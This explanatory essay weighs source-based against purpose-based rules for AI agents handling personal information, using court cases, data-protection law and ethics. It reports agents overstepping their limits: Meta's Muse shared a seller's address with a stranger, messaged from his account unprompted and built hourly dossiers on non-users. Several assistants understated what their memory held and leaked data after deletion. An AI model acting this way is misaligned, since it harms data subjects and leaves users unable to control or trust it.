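# Should AI agents judge the use of personal information by its source or by its purpose?

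## What an agent must decide when it handles personal information

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as web search, email and files. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a prompt and waits for the next one, an agent chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, often while its user is doing something else. Much of the information it handles is about people. The person a piece of information is about is called the data subject, and may be the agent's user or someone who has never heard of the agent.

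At nearly every step, an agent must decide whether it may put a particular fact about a person into a search, a file or a message. It could follow either of two kinds of rules. The first is based on where the information came from, so the agent may use information if it was public. The second is based on what the information will be used for. The two often give the same answer, but in some of the cases where they differ, the wrong answer puts a person in danger.

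### Five things an agent does with personal information

An agent gathers, infers, stores, combines and discloses personal information. It gathers more than the documents a user provides. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), a proposal for privacy settings, distinguishes what people knowingly submit from what they reveal without noticing, such as the options they hover over, the text they delete before sending a prompt, and their current location. An agent acting for someone also creates a record of its own work, such as which other agents it connected to and when.

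An agent can infer facts that nobody supplied. People give an agent their email so that it can schedule meetings, or their purchase history so that it can recommend products, and these records contain far more than either task needs. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal agents and their users' economic interests, points out that the user then no longer controls which parts the agent uses or what it infers from them. Any rule about information is hard to apply to an inferred fact, because the fact has no obvious source and no one agreed to its use.

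*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited the long-term memory of five commercial agents (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika) in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people, drew their details from a set of 83 personal attributes, and disclosed these to each agent over hundreds of conversations. They chose odd values so that an agent repeating one later must have taken it from the account's memory and not from general knowledge. The agents kept a wide range of attributes, including health. On average, the memory that users can inspect showed around 20% less than the agents had stored. When pasted text happened to contain a cue such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more and Claude 15% more. After the researchers deleted everything, all five agents still leaked some of it. Two invented people are a small sample, but they are enough to show that deletion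 was incomplete.

Aggregation means combining separate facts about a person into a profile that reveals more than each fact alone. Agents have unusual opportunities to do this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) singles out assistants that work across a user's personal and professional life, because they can carry information between settings that people usually keep apart.

Disclosure is the last decision and gets most of the attention. Jarin and colleagues tested whether Gemini would leak stored memory into an email to a third party. They measured a leakage rate of 31.9%, and the leaks included highly sensitive attributes. This was a proof of concept on one agent with adversarially crafted content, so the figure doesn't measure how often leaks happen in ordinary use. But the test shows that a fact someone mentioned in one conversation can leave the system in another.

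### Guarding the user's own data

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. As an experiment, he let Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched that month, deal with the buyers. Within a day he learned that a stranger had turned up outside his house late at night. Muse had agreed to a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address for the pickup, according to an Associated Press report of October 19, which the Utah outlet KSL ran as *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there and knew about none of this.

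The explanation turned out to be rather dull. Robb had granted Muse an "always allow" permission when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, and he had put his pickup address into a template for replies to buyers. He had assumed that the agent would check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer. (Muse also made a plainer mistake. On another item it suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged.)

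Users of Meta's AI agent, Muse, can limit a permission to a single task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. Executives reasonably worried that people who must approve every small step will start approving by reflex. But a standing permission doesn't account for how the sensitivity of a home address changes with the circumstances. The address is a routine detail when the agent gives it to a buyer whom the seller expects on Saturday morning, but it is sensitive when the agent gives it to a stranger at night and the seller knows nothing of the sale.

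Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. Disconnecting apps limits what an agent can read next, but Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) that there is "no taking back" what it has already read.

An agent can also give away data when nobody has granted permission. In one experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers set up an agent for a fictional owner called Danny and planted sensitive details in his email without marking them as secret. Then someone other than Danny asked the agent for information from the mailbox, and the agent returned the details unredacted. They were in a thread about the reimbursement for a shoe return, and a filter that looked only for messages marked confidential would have missed them.

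The simplest way for an agent to guard a user's data is to follow a list of which items may go to which parties. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes software that uses such a list to allow or block requests, and asks the user when the list gives no clear answer. This works because the user is usually the data subject, knows what is at stake and is available to answer.

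### Collecting data about someone else

When the agent collects facts about a third person, the user receives the information, and nobody in the conversation speaks for that person.

Meta's Muse agent compiles dossiers on people as a routine part of its work. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the agent's internal instructions and found that Muse updates these dossiers every hour. They cover its users and the people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who have never used Muse. They record how the user and a contact met, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Meta did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that users can tell it to forget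 specific things.

The reply answers a question about users well, but it doesn't help the friend whose quarrel is now in someone else's dossier, because only the user has the choice and control that Meta describes. The friend chose to tell one person something. A rule for agents has to settle whether that amounts to permission for a file that is updated hourly, and asking the user can't settle it.

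When an agent searches for a person, collecting personal information is the task itself, and the user may want the information for reasons that person would welcome, tolerate or dread.

### Source rules and purpose rules

Both kinds of rules are decision procedures. Under each, the agent uses the facts it has to answer a question about them, and it can act on the answer.

A source rule permits or forbids a use of personal information based on where the information was obtained. Examples are "agents may use public records" and "agents may not use what they read in private messages." To apply the rule, the agent checks the information's provenance, which is the recorded history of where it came from and what anyone has done to it since. The agent allows the use if the origin is permitted and refuses it otherwise. It does not consider the user's reasons, so two users who want the same fact from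 the same place get the same answer.

A purpose rule permits or forbids a use of information according to its aim. The agent checks whether that aim is acceptable and whether the action it is about to take with the information serves it. The answer can therefore differ between two users who want the same fact. Data protection law has a related principle, purpose limitation, which bars the use of data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it was collected. A third approach, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, treats source and purpose as parts of a whole flow of information and compares that flow with the norms of its social setting.

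An agent can look up where a web page came from, but not why someone wants it. To apply a purpose rule, it must therefore rely on the declared purpose, which the user, a company, or the agent itself states. The person's actual purpose may be different.

The case of Robb's address shows that much also depends on how a rule is worded. Under a source rule, the agent sends the address because it comes from a template that its user wrote for buyers. Under a purpose rule, the result depends on how specifically the purpose is described. If the purpose is to arrange a pickup, the buyer needs the address and the agent sends it. If the purpose is to sell the keyboard on terms and at a time that Robb has accepted, the agent has to wait for him before sending the message. Source rules can be loose too, since "public" can mean whatever a search engine returns or only what an official register publishes.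 Any comparison of the two kinds of rule has to fix the wording first, because otherwise supporters of either kind can win by quietly redrafting their rule after seeing the case.

### Why the best rule may not be the moral truth

Which of these rules an agent should follow is a different question from which one better describes what makes a use of information right or wrong, though the second is a reasonable question for a philosopher.

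The distinction between a criterion of right and a decision procedure comes from a dispute about utilitarianism. Critics of act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, objected that nobody could apply it to concrete situations. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A theory can give a correct account of what makes acts right even if it is useless for making decisions. Later utilitarians have relied heavily on this reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Railton's 1984 work for the claim that utility is a criterion of right, not a decision procedure.

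Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives several reasons why people should not make everyday decisions by calculating the consequences case by case. People often don't know all their options, what each would lead to, or how good or likely the results would be. Finding out can take more time than it saves, as when a person spends months comparing two cheap bicycles and walks to work in the meantime. People also miscalculate in their own favour, underestimating the harm that their gains cause to others. Finally, people need assurance about how others will behave. If everyone knew that others would lie or steal whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, they would put their effort into self-protection and trust hardly anyone. Hooker thinks that each of these problems alone is enough to rule out case-by-case calculation for everyday use, and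 that people do better with a set of familiar rules.

He is writing about human beings, but the list largely applies to agents too. An agent sees a typed request and perhaps some files, and from these it must guess at a relationship that may go back twenty years. Inquiring further has a drawback, because finding out whether a person would object usually means collecting more information about that person. There is also reason to expect an agent's mistakes to be biased towards the user over an absent stranger, because developers build agents to complete their users' tasks.

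Assurance is perhaps the most important consideration here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a rule that lets doctors take organs from a healthy patient without consent whenever they believe this will do the most good. Doctors would sometimes be wrong, and patients who knew of the rule would stay away from hospitals. An agent that hands over an address whenever the consequences look favourable on balance gives everyone with an address a similar reason to distrust it.

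A rule can therefore be cruder than the moral standard it serves and still be the better rule to follow. A rule should be judged by how it performs across all the cases in which agents apply it, with the information they actually have, so a single bad result does not refute it. Hooker acknowledges the uncomfortable consequence that if a theory prescribes rules for making decisions but does not use them to determine which acts are right, people can be condemned for following those rules.

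### Finding Dana

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a woman called Dana. Her address is in a public property register. Public race results show where she runs on Saturdays. A forum post under a pseudonym mentions her illness. An email in the user's inbox contains her new phone number.

Suppose three users make the request. One is suing Dana and has to deliver the court papers that notify her of the case. Another is organizing a reunion and wants to invite her. The third is a former partner, who also says the request is for a reunion.

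The agent could do all five things with Dana's information in a few minutes. It could gather the register entry and the race results, infer from details in the forum post that she wrote it, combine these into a profile, store the profile in its memory of the user, and disclose it in the reply. The phone number fits both of the situations described above. It is in the user's mailbox, so software that protects user data would treat it as the user's, but it is Dana's number and she chose who got it.

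Her four facts come from four different places, so a rule based on source sorts them by where they came from, whoever is asking. A rule based on purpose sorts the requests instead, but only as far as the agent can tell them apart. The organizer and the former partner may type the same sentence as their task framing, which is the description of the task that the agent receives. The agent can't tell from the wording alone whether that description is true.

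A rule for agents in cases like Dana's has to meet three tests that a moral standard need not meet. It must be trainable, so that developers can teach a model to apply it correctly, including in situations the training never covered. It must be auditable, so that someone who was not there can establish afterwards whether the agent followed it. This requires what *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) calls traceability, the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which an agent acted. Finally, it must be robust to false task framing, so that it protects Dana even if the person looking for her lies.

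## The case for judging by source

Nobody can get around a source rule by lying about their reasons. Dana's former partner gains nothing by inventing a reunion, because any other user would get the same information. That may not reassure Dana, but it is an advantage in a rule for agents, and supporters of source rules claim several more.

### What the rule has going for it

A source rule is predictable, partly because software can detect a login page more easily than a motive such as a grudge. An agent can check whether a page opens without a password before using anything on it, and whoever posted the page can run the same check. American computer-crime law already works roughly this way, according to ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, a March 2026 paper from a Washington think tank that wants developers to keep broad access to the open web. In *Van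 Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the federal hacking statute applies when people enter parts of a computer system that are off limits to them, not when they look at information otherwise available to them. A federal appeals court then concluded in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that automatically copying public LinkedIn profiles probably doesn't violate the statute, because anyone can view them without logging in.

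Source rules also spare users from having to explain their searches. Under a purpose rule, an agent that has only a typed sentence about the user's purpose must either believe it or ask for more. Many people have good reasons for looking someone up that they would rather not share. A tenant, for example, may want to know whether a prospective landlord has a history of evicting people. The tenant should not have to justify that search to software, which may well store the answer.

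The tenant may also be worse than the landlord at explaining why they want the information. If access depends on a good explanation, it goes to people who write well, know which reasons sound respectable, or belong to a profession that vouches for them. Under a source rule, both can get the same court records.

Judging by source matters particularly to journalists and researchers, who often can't state a precise purpose for searching public records until they see what the records show. The US Supreme Court has protected the press on something close to a source rule. Hartzog (2019) recounts three of the cases in *The Public Information Fallacy*, although he criticizes how American law uses the word "public". In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a broadcaster had taken a rape victim's name from courthouse records open to inspection, and the Court warned that liability would lead to "timidity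 and self-censorship". *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) and *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) also protected the publication of lawfully obtained facts. These aren't pure source rulings, because the Court considered whether the subject was of public significance, but the publishers did not have to prove good motives.

Anderson's *The Mythical Right to Obscurity* defends the idea that there is no privacy in public. It begins with people who filmed police misconduct and put the videos online. Police in several states arrested them under wiretapping laws. The officers wanted to keep the footage private, while the public wanted to hold them to account. Under a purpose rule, someone has to decide whether a person with a camera is exposing misconduct or harassing an officer, and the officer would probably call it harassment.

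Finally, there is an argument from parity: if any member of the public may read a register, it seems odd to forbid an agent to read it on that person's behalf. The ban would not stop an ex-partner willing to spend an afternoon searching, and it would mostly burden people who are bad at searching. A serious objection is that an agent can combine in minutes what would take a person days to find. But that is an objection to building profiles, and a supporter of source rules can accept it while still holding that each record is open to everyone.

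### Two working versions

ITIF notes that California's consumer privacy act exempts "publicly available information" from many of its most restrictive provisions. The think tank wants policymakers elsewhere to be similarly permissive. It proposes that they regulate harmful outputs rather than training data, and that they encourage voluntary norms under which agents identify themselves to the people they deal with. It also proposes a safe harbor from liability for developers who respect websites' machine-readable opt-outs, filter out sensitive personal information and describe in general terms what data they used.

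ITIF's example of its proposal on outputs, a ban on disclosing *non-public* personal information, is still a source rule, applied when information leaves the system instead of when it enters. Dana's address is in a public register, so the ban wouldn't cover it. The disclosure norms would help her if an agent telephoned her, but not if it only looked her up. The filter in the safe harbor is more protective, but it is also a concession that source alone is not enough, because it removes some information for being sensitive even though the source is open.

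ITIF acknowledges that agents add a difficulty. An agent working through its user's accounts can read data that is closed to the public but open to the user, such as email. ITIF's paper calls this data "private-but-available," and a rule about the open web doesn't cover it. The paper raises the question of how agents should use this access but offers no rule for it, so a source rule for agents needs at least one more clause than a source rule for web crawlers.

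Anthropic publishes source-based rules for ClaudeBot, the crawler that gathers training data from public web pages. ClaudeBot stays out of password-protected pages, doesn't bypass the CAPTCHA tests that sites use to keep out bots, and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's operator tells crawlers what to leave alone. Website owners can read these rules and know what to expect. Anthropic also sets limits on purpose. It says that it does not use personal data in its training material to contact people, build profiles of them or market anything to them, and that it does not sell the data. Anthropic can make such promises fairly easily because it knows its own purposes, whereas an agent has to work with whatever purpose its user has in mind.

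### The third-party doctrine in 2026

American constitutional law has had its own source rule for fifty years. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily handed to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this to a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Court reasoned that anyone who reveals their affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass that information on.

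Problems arose when phone companies and Google began to hold far more revealing records. *Chatrie v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026, arose from the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over data about phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. The data came from Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. Google eventually identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that he had given up his privacy in the data by letting Google collect it.

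Six of the nine justices rejected the government's position that there had been no search. Justice Kagan's majority opinion followed *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court had refused to extend the doctrine to phone companies' location records. She wrote that location data reveals much more than a deposit slip, and that people do not really "share" it when they use a phone in the ordinary way. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy.

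The Court distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* without overruling them, so the doctrine still applies, but to fewer cases. The ruling limits only the government, not a private person's agent. Still, it weakens the argument that an agent may freely use a fact because its subject once gave it to a company.

The ruling offers more support to people who favor firm rules. The government had proposed that obtaining a couple of hours of location data should not count as a search. Kagan objected that nobody could say whether such a grace period would end after six hours or a day, or whether the police could make another request later the same day. She also insisted that whether the police have conducted a search can't depend on what they find, since an officer can't know that in advance. The Court kept a bright-line rule but changed where the line falls. The justices left the separate question of whether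 this search was reasonable, given the warrant, to the lower court.

### Clearview AI v Alberta

A Canadian court has dealt more directly with the choice between source and purpose. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of face images from the web and built a facial recognition database that it marketed to police. In December 2021 Alberta's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop collecting images of people in the province and delete those it had. Clearview challenged the order in court, arguing among other things that the images were publicly available.

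Alberta's privacy statute generally requires consent before an organization collects, uses or discloses personal information, with an exception for publicly available information. Scassa's *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* describes three conditions in the regulation for the relevant exception. The information had to appear in a publication, "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", in print or electronic form; the publication had to be available to the public; and it had to be reasonable to assume that the person concerned had provided the information. The commissioner read "publication" as excluding social media, and in 2025 Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench accepted that reading as reasonable.

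Feasby then found that the exception, read that way, violated the freedom of expression guaranteed by Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Scraping by a bot can be protected expression when it is part of a process that conveys meaning to someone. The exception was flawed because it was "source-based, not purpose-based", according to the judgment as quoted in Slaw's *Albert’s Court Finds Privacy Regulation Unconstitutional*. The regulation left the internet off its list of sources, which put Google in the same position as Clearview, since both copy personal information from web pages without asking. He saw no pressing reason to make ordinary search engines get consent from everyone whose information they index. The commissioner might choose to leave Google alone, but that wasn't enough to make the regulation valid, because a law's validity can't depend on whom an official decides to pursue.

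His remedy was to strike out the words about magazines, books and newspapers. "Publication" now has its ordinary meaning, which he described as "something that has been intentionally made public". That includes images people post online without privacy settings.

Clearview still lost, because the statute also forbids organizations to use personal information except for reasonable purposes, and that test survived. Feasby called the combination "belt and suspenders". Canada's privacy commissioners had described Clearview's purpose as the mass identification and surveillance of individuals by a private company for commercial ends. They noted that the database included children and kept people's face prints even after the original images had gone from the web. Feasby found their conclusion reasonable and upheld the order. He added that a finding against Clearview's purpose would not threaten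 other organizations, because the test is applied to each one individually. Alberta OIPC's *Judicial Reviews*, the commissioner's page on the case, listed an appeal for October 9, 2026.

The judgment supports source rules less than it first appears to. Feasby was willing to allow the whole unprotected web as a source, but he also had a purpose test to limit how the information was used. Without that test, his definition of "publication" would apply equally to a search engine and a facial recognition database built on the same photographs.

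### What does "public" mean?

The British Columbia courts reached a different conclusion about the same kind of photograph. On February 18, 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled that the province's commissioner had reasonably found that the images Clearview scraped were not "publicly available", according to the law firm Torkin Manes. A lower court there had distinguished social media from books and newspapers because people control their own pages and can take things down at any time, according to another firm, Deeth Williams Wall. Much of the difference is because Clearview did not pursue its free-expression argument in that court. But an agent told to use "publicly available" information would have to treat the same open profile differently in two neighboring provinces.

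Hartzog argues that this sort of confusion is widespread because "public" has no settled meaning in law or policy. It can mean that anyone could get the information, that many people already know it, or that society has an interest in it. It can also mean only "not private", which makes "this isn't private because it's public" a circular argument. Or it can mean that an authority has deliberately released the information, as with an official register.

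In real cases, information can be public in one of these senses but not in another. American courts have tended to treat any web page without a password as accessible to all, so an obscure family blog has the same status as a major sports site. After Oliver Sipple helped foil an assassination attempt on President Ford in 1975, newspapers revealed that he was gay, which his parents hadn't known. A California court dismissed his claim largely because hundreds of people in several cities already knew. In 2016, Danish researchers released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers about drug use and sexual preferences. When critics objected, one researcher replied that the data was "already public".

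An agent would face the same problem with leaks, with listings by data brokers (companies that compile and sell personal information), and with pages people wrote for a few friends. The table applies four of Hartzog's meanings to an ordinary person's details in each place.

| "Public" means | Hacked customer list on an open site | Free data-broker listing | Unprotected family blog |
|---|---|---|---|
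| Anyone can reach it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many people know it | No | No | No |
| Society has an interest in it | Perhaps in the breach, rarely in one customer | Rarely | Rarely |
| An authority released it | No | Only items copied from official records | No |

The loosest meaning of "public" permits everything in the table and is also the easiest for software to check. Hartzog concludes that calling something public is a value judgment presented as an observation, and that the choice of definition largely determines the result. I think this is hard to dispute, at least for the marginal cases that concern him. He accepts that some things, like the Super Bowl halftime show, are public on nearly any definition.

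The fact that information is publicly accessible doesn't settle what even search engines may do with it. In August 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner asked the Federal Court to make Google de-list specific results after Google had refused to, as The Canadian Press reported in *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court*.

### A narrower definition

A supporter of source rules can answer that Hartzog has found a drafting problem. If "public" is vague, developers should replace it with a rule that an agent may use information only if the person it concerns, or an official register, has lawfully published it. Hartzog himself calls official designation the most concrete meaning of "public", since a legislature or agency has usually weighed the risks before releasing a record.

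This fixes many of the problems. The hacked list no longer counts as public, however many sites have copied it. Neither does the broker's listing, except for items that the agent can trace to a register or to the person. Gossip posted by other people no longer counts as public either.

The new definition is harder to apply, however, because the agent needs to know who published a fact and whether they did so lawfully, and it often can't tell either from a web address. Scassa raises this problem with Alberta's rule, which still depends on whether it is reasonable to assume that the person provided the information. Photographs of people at friends' parties and family events end up online, and much else on the web is rumor, accusation or images shared without consent. An agent reading such a page has to guess who supplied the material. That is easier than guessing a motive but harder than checking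 whether a page requires a password. Reliable labels on data would help where they exist.

The definition also weakens the best argument for source rules. A newspaper investigation of a politician comes from neither the politician nor an official register, so the agent could not use it. Developers can add an exception for the press, but then they have to decide what counts as the press and whether the exception should also cover an old local story about a private person's arrest.

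It also doesn't protect the family blog, which its author published lawfully and left open, perhaps expecting twenty readers. Under Feasby's definition, the blog would count as intentionally public because its author didn't use a privacy setting. That may be a fair inference about someone who wants to be found, but it is a poor one about someone who never thought a stranger would look. OkCupid's users had also written their own answers, but for people who might want to date them.

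### Dana gets one answer

The loose rule lets the agent use anything on the open web, including Dana's property record, her race results and the forum post about her illness. The agent can't use the phone number in the user's email unless the rule also allows information from private accounts. It gives the same reply to the person suing her, the reunion organizer and the former partner.

The narrower rule changes the reply in a rather awkward way. The agent would leave out the race results if the organizers published them and Dana did not, and it would still leave out her phone number. But it could use the forum post, because Dana wrote it. Only the fact that she is the author lacks a permitted source. Unless the rule also covers inferences, the agent might work out that the post is hers and reveal an illness she had deliberately written about under another name.

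The address qualifies under either version because an official register, one of the best possible sources, published it lawfully. The person suing Dana can have the court papers delivered and the organizer can send an invitation, but the former partner, who may be dangerous to her, also learns where she lives. Developers could remove the register from the list of permitted sources, but the agent would then also refuse to give the address to the person suing her.

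## The case for judging by purpose

Supporters of purpose rules begin with what each of the three users would do with Dana's address. They argue that an address in a register affects Dana only when someone uses it, so a rule that ignores the use would treat a court summons and a threat the same way.

### One fact, several uses

EU privacy regulators considered a similar case in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). A car manufacturer finds a fault that could cause serious accidents and asks the national vehicle registry for the current owners' details, which are likely to be more up to date than its own sales records. The regulators thought this use was probably acceptable, since it clearly benefits the owners and few of them would object. The registry's contract bars the manufacturer from using the same list for marketing. A rule based only on the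 source would have to allow both the recall and the marketing or block both.

People also hand over information for a reason. In another of the regulators' examples, a customer orders a weekly box of organic vegetables and gives the retailer her address and bank details. The retailer can use them to deliver the box and take payment. It can't assume that she would also accept offers for dairy products, or that it may pass her phone number and purchase history to an organic butcher who has opened nearby. She gave the retailer all of this information herself, so the source is the same for every use. Under the third-party doctrine, she took the risk that the retailer would pass it on, but supporters of purpose rules think she agreed only to have it used for her order.

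A purpose rule is sometimes more permissive than a source rule. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an assistant that has broad access to its user's personal data and has to schedule a medical appointment. It may need to give the clinic the user's medical history, but it should leave out their finances. If both are in the same private files, a source rule that protects the financial information also keeps the medical history from the clinic.

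### The European test

The best-developed purpose rule is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), or GDPR. It places most duties on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not further process it in a way incompatible with those purposes.

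The Article 29 Working Party had interpreted the same phrase in the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive. "Specified" means the controller decides on the purpose by the time it collects the data, in enough detail to tell which uses fall outside it. "Marketing purposes" and "improving users' experience" are usually too vague. "Explicit" means the controller expresses the purpose so that the people concerned and the regulator understand it the same way. "Legitimate" means the purpose complies with the law in general, including employment and consumer law.

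The law forbids only uses that are incompatible with the original purpose, so a new use doesn't have to match it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) lists three ways to justify a new use: the person's consent, a law that provides for it, or compatibility. Under Article 6(4), the controller must consider at least five factors when assessing compatibility.

The table applies them to Dana's register entry, assuming the register exists to let people find out who owns a property. This goes somewhat beyond the law, because lawmakers wrote the test for controllers reusing data they already hold, not for an agent reading someone else's register.

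| Factor in Article 6(4) | Delivering court papers | Inviting her to a reunion | A former partner tracking her down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close if the case concerns the property, looser otherwise | Weak | None |
| Context of collection | Dana had to register, but owners can expect legal notices | Dana had to register and wouldn't expect this, though she may not mind | Dana had to register and would never expect this |
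| Nature of the data | A home address, not in a specially protected category | The same | The same in law, but far more sensitive for her |
| Consequences for her | A lawsuit, which she can answer | A letter, which she can ignore | Possibly violence |
| Safeguards | Give the address only to whoever delivers the papers | Send the invitation without revealing the address | None short of refusing |

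The second row counts against official registers, which a narrow source rule favors. The regulators wanted a stricter assessment when the law had required people to provide their data, because they had no choice. Dana couldn't have bought her house without registering it, whereas joining a social network would have been optional.

The last row is probably the most useful for agents. Under the compatibility test, the agent can look for a way to achieve the purpose that exposes less personal information. The reunion organizer needs Dana to receive an invitation but doesn't need to know where she lives, so an agent that can send post could mail it to her without telling the organizer her address.

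All this assumes that the agent knows which column it is in, and the former partner will claim to be in the middle one.

The test is also rather loose. Article 6(4) gives the factors no weights and doesn't say that the list is complete. The regulators wrote their opinion partly because EU countries were applying the same phrase differently, but the opinion leaves some of its own examples unresolved. In one, a local authority wants to search its housing grant database for addresses with several claimants, which may reveal illegally converted flats without fire precautions. Tenants would be safer, but some might face penalties, and none of them expected a fire inspection when they applied for a grant. The regulators called this a borderline case, and two careful agents could easily disagree about it.

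Many requests are easier to judge, and the regulators expected controllers to recognise clearly compatible or incompatible uses at once and save the full analysis for the rest. In the UK's version of the Regulation, a 2025 Act set out the same five factors and added a list of new purposes to treat as compatible, such as some scientific research and archiving in the public interest. Ministers can add to the list with Parliament's approval. The list is easier to apply than five unweighted factors, but it loses some of the sensitivity to circumstances that made the test attractive.

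### Schrems v Meta

European law also uses a source rule. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing data in special categories such as health and sexual orientation. Article 9(2)(e) makes an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". Like the narrower definition of "public", this exception depends on who published the information.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tested how far this exception goes. He had mentioned at a panel discussion open to the public that he was gay. Meta was collecting data about his visits to other companies' websites and apps, which it could use to identify an interest in topics such as sexual orientation and target advertisements at him. Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether his remark had authorized Meta to do this.

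The case first went to Rantos (2024), an adviser to the Court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos*, he thought a public statement of this kind made the data manifestly public, "without, however, permitting their processing for the purposes of personalised advertising" (quoted in Euronews, 2024). On this view, personal data can come from a public source and still be off limits for some purposes.

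In October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled more narrowly in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* that Schrems's statement about his sexual orientation did not authorise Meta to aggregate and analyse other data about it, obtained from partners' websites and apps, for personalised advertising. According to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems*, the Court left it to the Austrian court to decide whether he had manifestly made his orientation public at all. The Court also held that data minimisation, the principle that a controller may process only the data its purpose requires, stops a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data.

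The ruling on Schrems's remark is partly about source, although people who favor purpose rules like to cite the case. Meta's tracking records were separate data from his remark, so publishing the remark did not make them public. For an agent, this means that a person who mentions an illness in public has not made every other record of it public. Dana's forum post fits the exception less well than Schrems's remark, because she used a pseudonym and so did not manifestly publish anything about herself.

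### Should collection be free?

The GDPR restricts collection as well as use. In 2014 some influential Americans wanted to put much less weight on collection. Craig Mundie of Microsoft argued that regulators should concentrate on how companies use data, and a report on big data by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) made a similar argument. The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized this approach in his 2014 post *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*.

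The proposal responded to a real problem with privacy law, which had relied on telling people about collection and getting their consent to new uses. Landau (2015), writing in *Science*, observed that notice makes little sense when collection consists of many small pieces of information, and that people face too many complicated decisions for consent to be realistic. American law already had some rules about use. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices* cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which limits the use of credit data to decisions about matters like lending, jobs and housing, and a law that stops employers and health insurers from using genetic data in their decisions.

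In those laws, however, the government decides which uses are acceptable, while the newer proposals tended to leave that to industry. According to O'Reilly, Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, objected that businesses would then collect everything.

Nissenbaum (2017) made a more basic objection in *Deregulating Collection*. She rejects "big data exceptionalism", her term for the belief that big data's benefits are incompatible with limits on collection. In a lecture on the same theme, which Schneier summarized in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, she drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. One person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's affairs, even if they never do. A company that holds a detailed file on someone therefore has power over them before it uses the file.

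Nissenbaum's position seems stronger for agents, partly for practical reasons. A rule that applies only to use lets an agent read everything it can find about Dana as long as its reply is discreet. But agents can leak even deleted information, as Jarin and colleagues found, so the surest way to keep one from revealing Dana's illness is for it never to open the forum.

Mundie's side has a point about searches, because an agent often can't tell what a page contains until it has read it, and a search for Dana's name will return her race results even if nobody wants them. A limit on collection therefore has to cover what the agent looks for and what it keeps, since it can't cover everything the agent happens to see.

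### What agents do to a declared purpose

Purpose limitation works best when an organization knows in advance what it will do with data. On January 8, 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on what happens when the system is an agent. *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, advises companies to measure themselves against the report.

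The ICO warns that organizations may set purposes too broadly in order to leave room for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. "Helping users with their tasks" describes what a personal agent is for, but it covers Dana's reunion, her lawsuit and her stalking. By the EU regulators' standard, it isn't a specified purpose, because nobody could say what falls outside it. According to the compliance company NAVEX, the ICO wants a specified purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use.

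In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) think the ICO has misunderstood the technology. They argue that an agent's purpose can be too wide only if its programming allows it, because the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the agent's tools strictly limit that purpose. If an agent reads more personal data than it needs, a developer failed to restrict its access. Regulators should therefore look at developers' decisions about tools and permissions.

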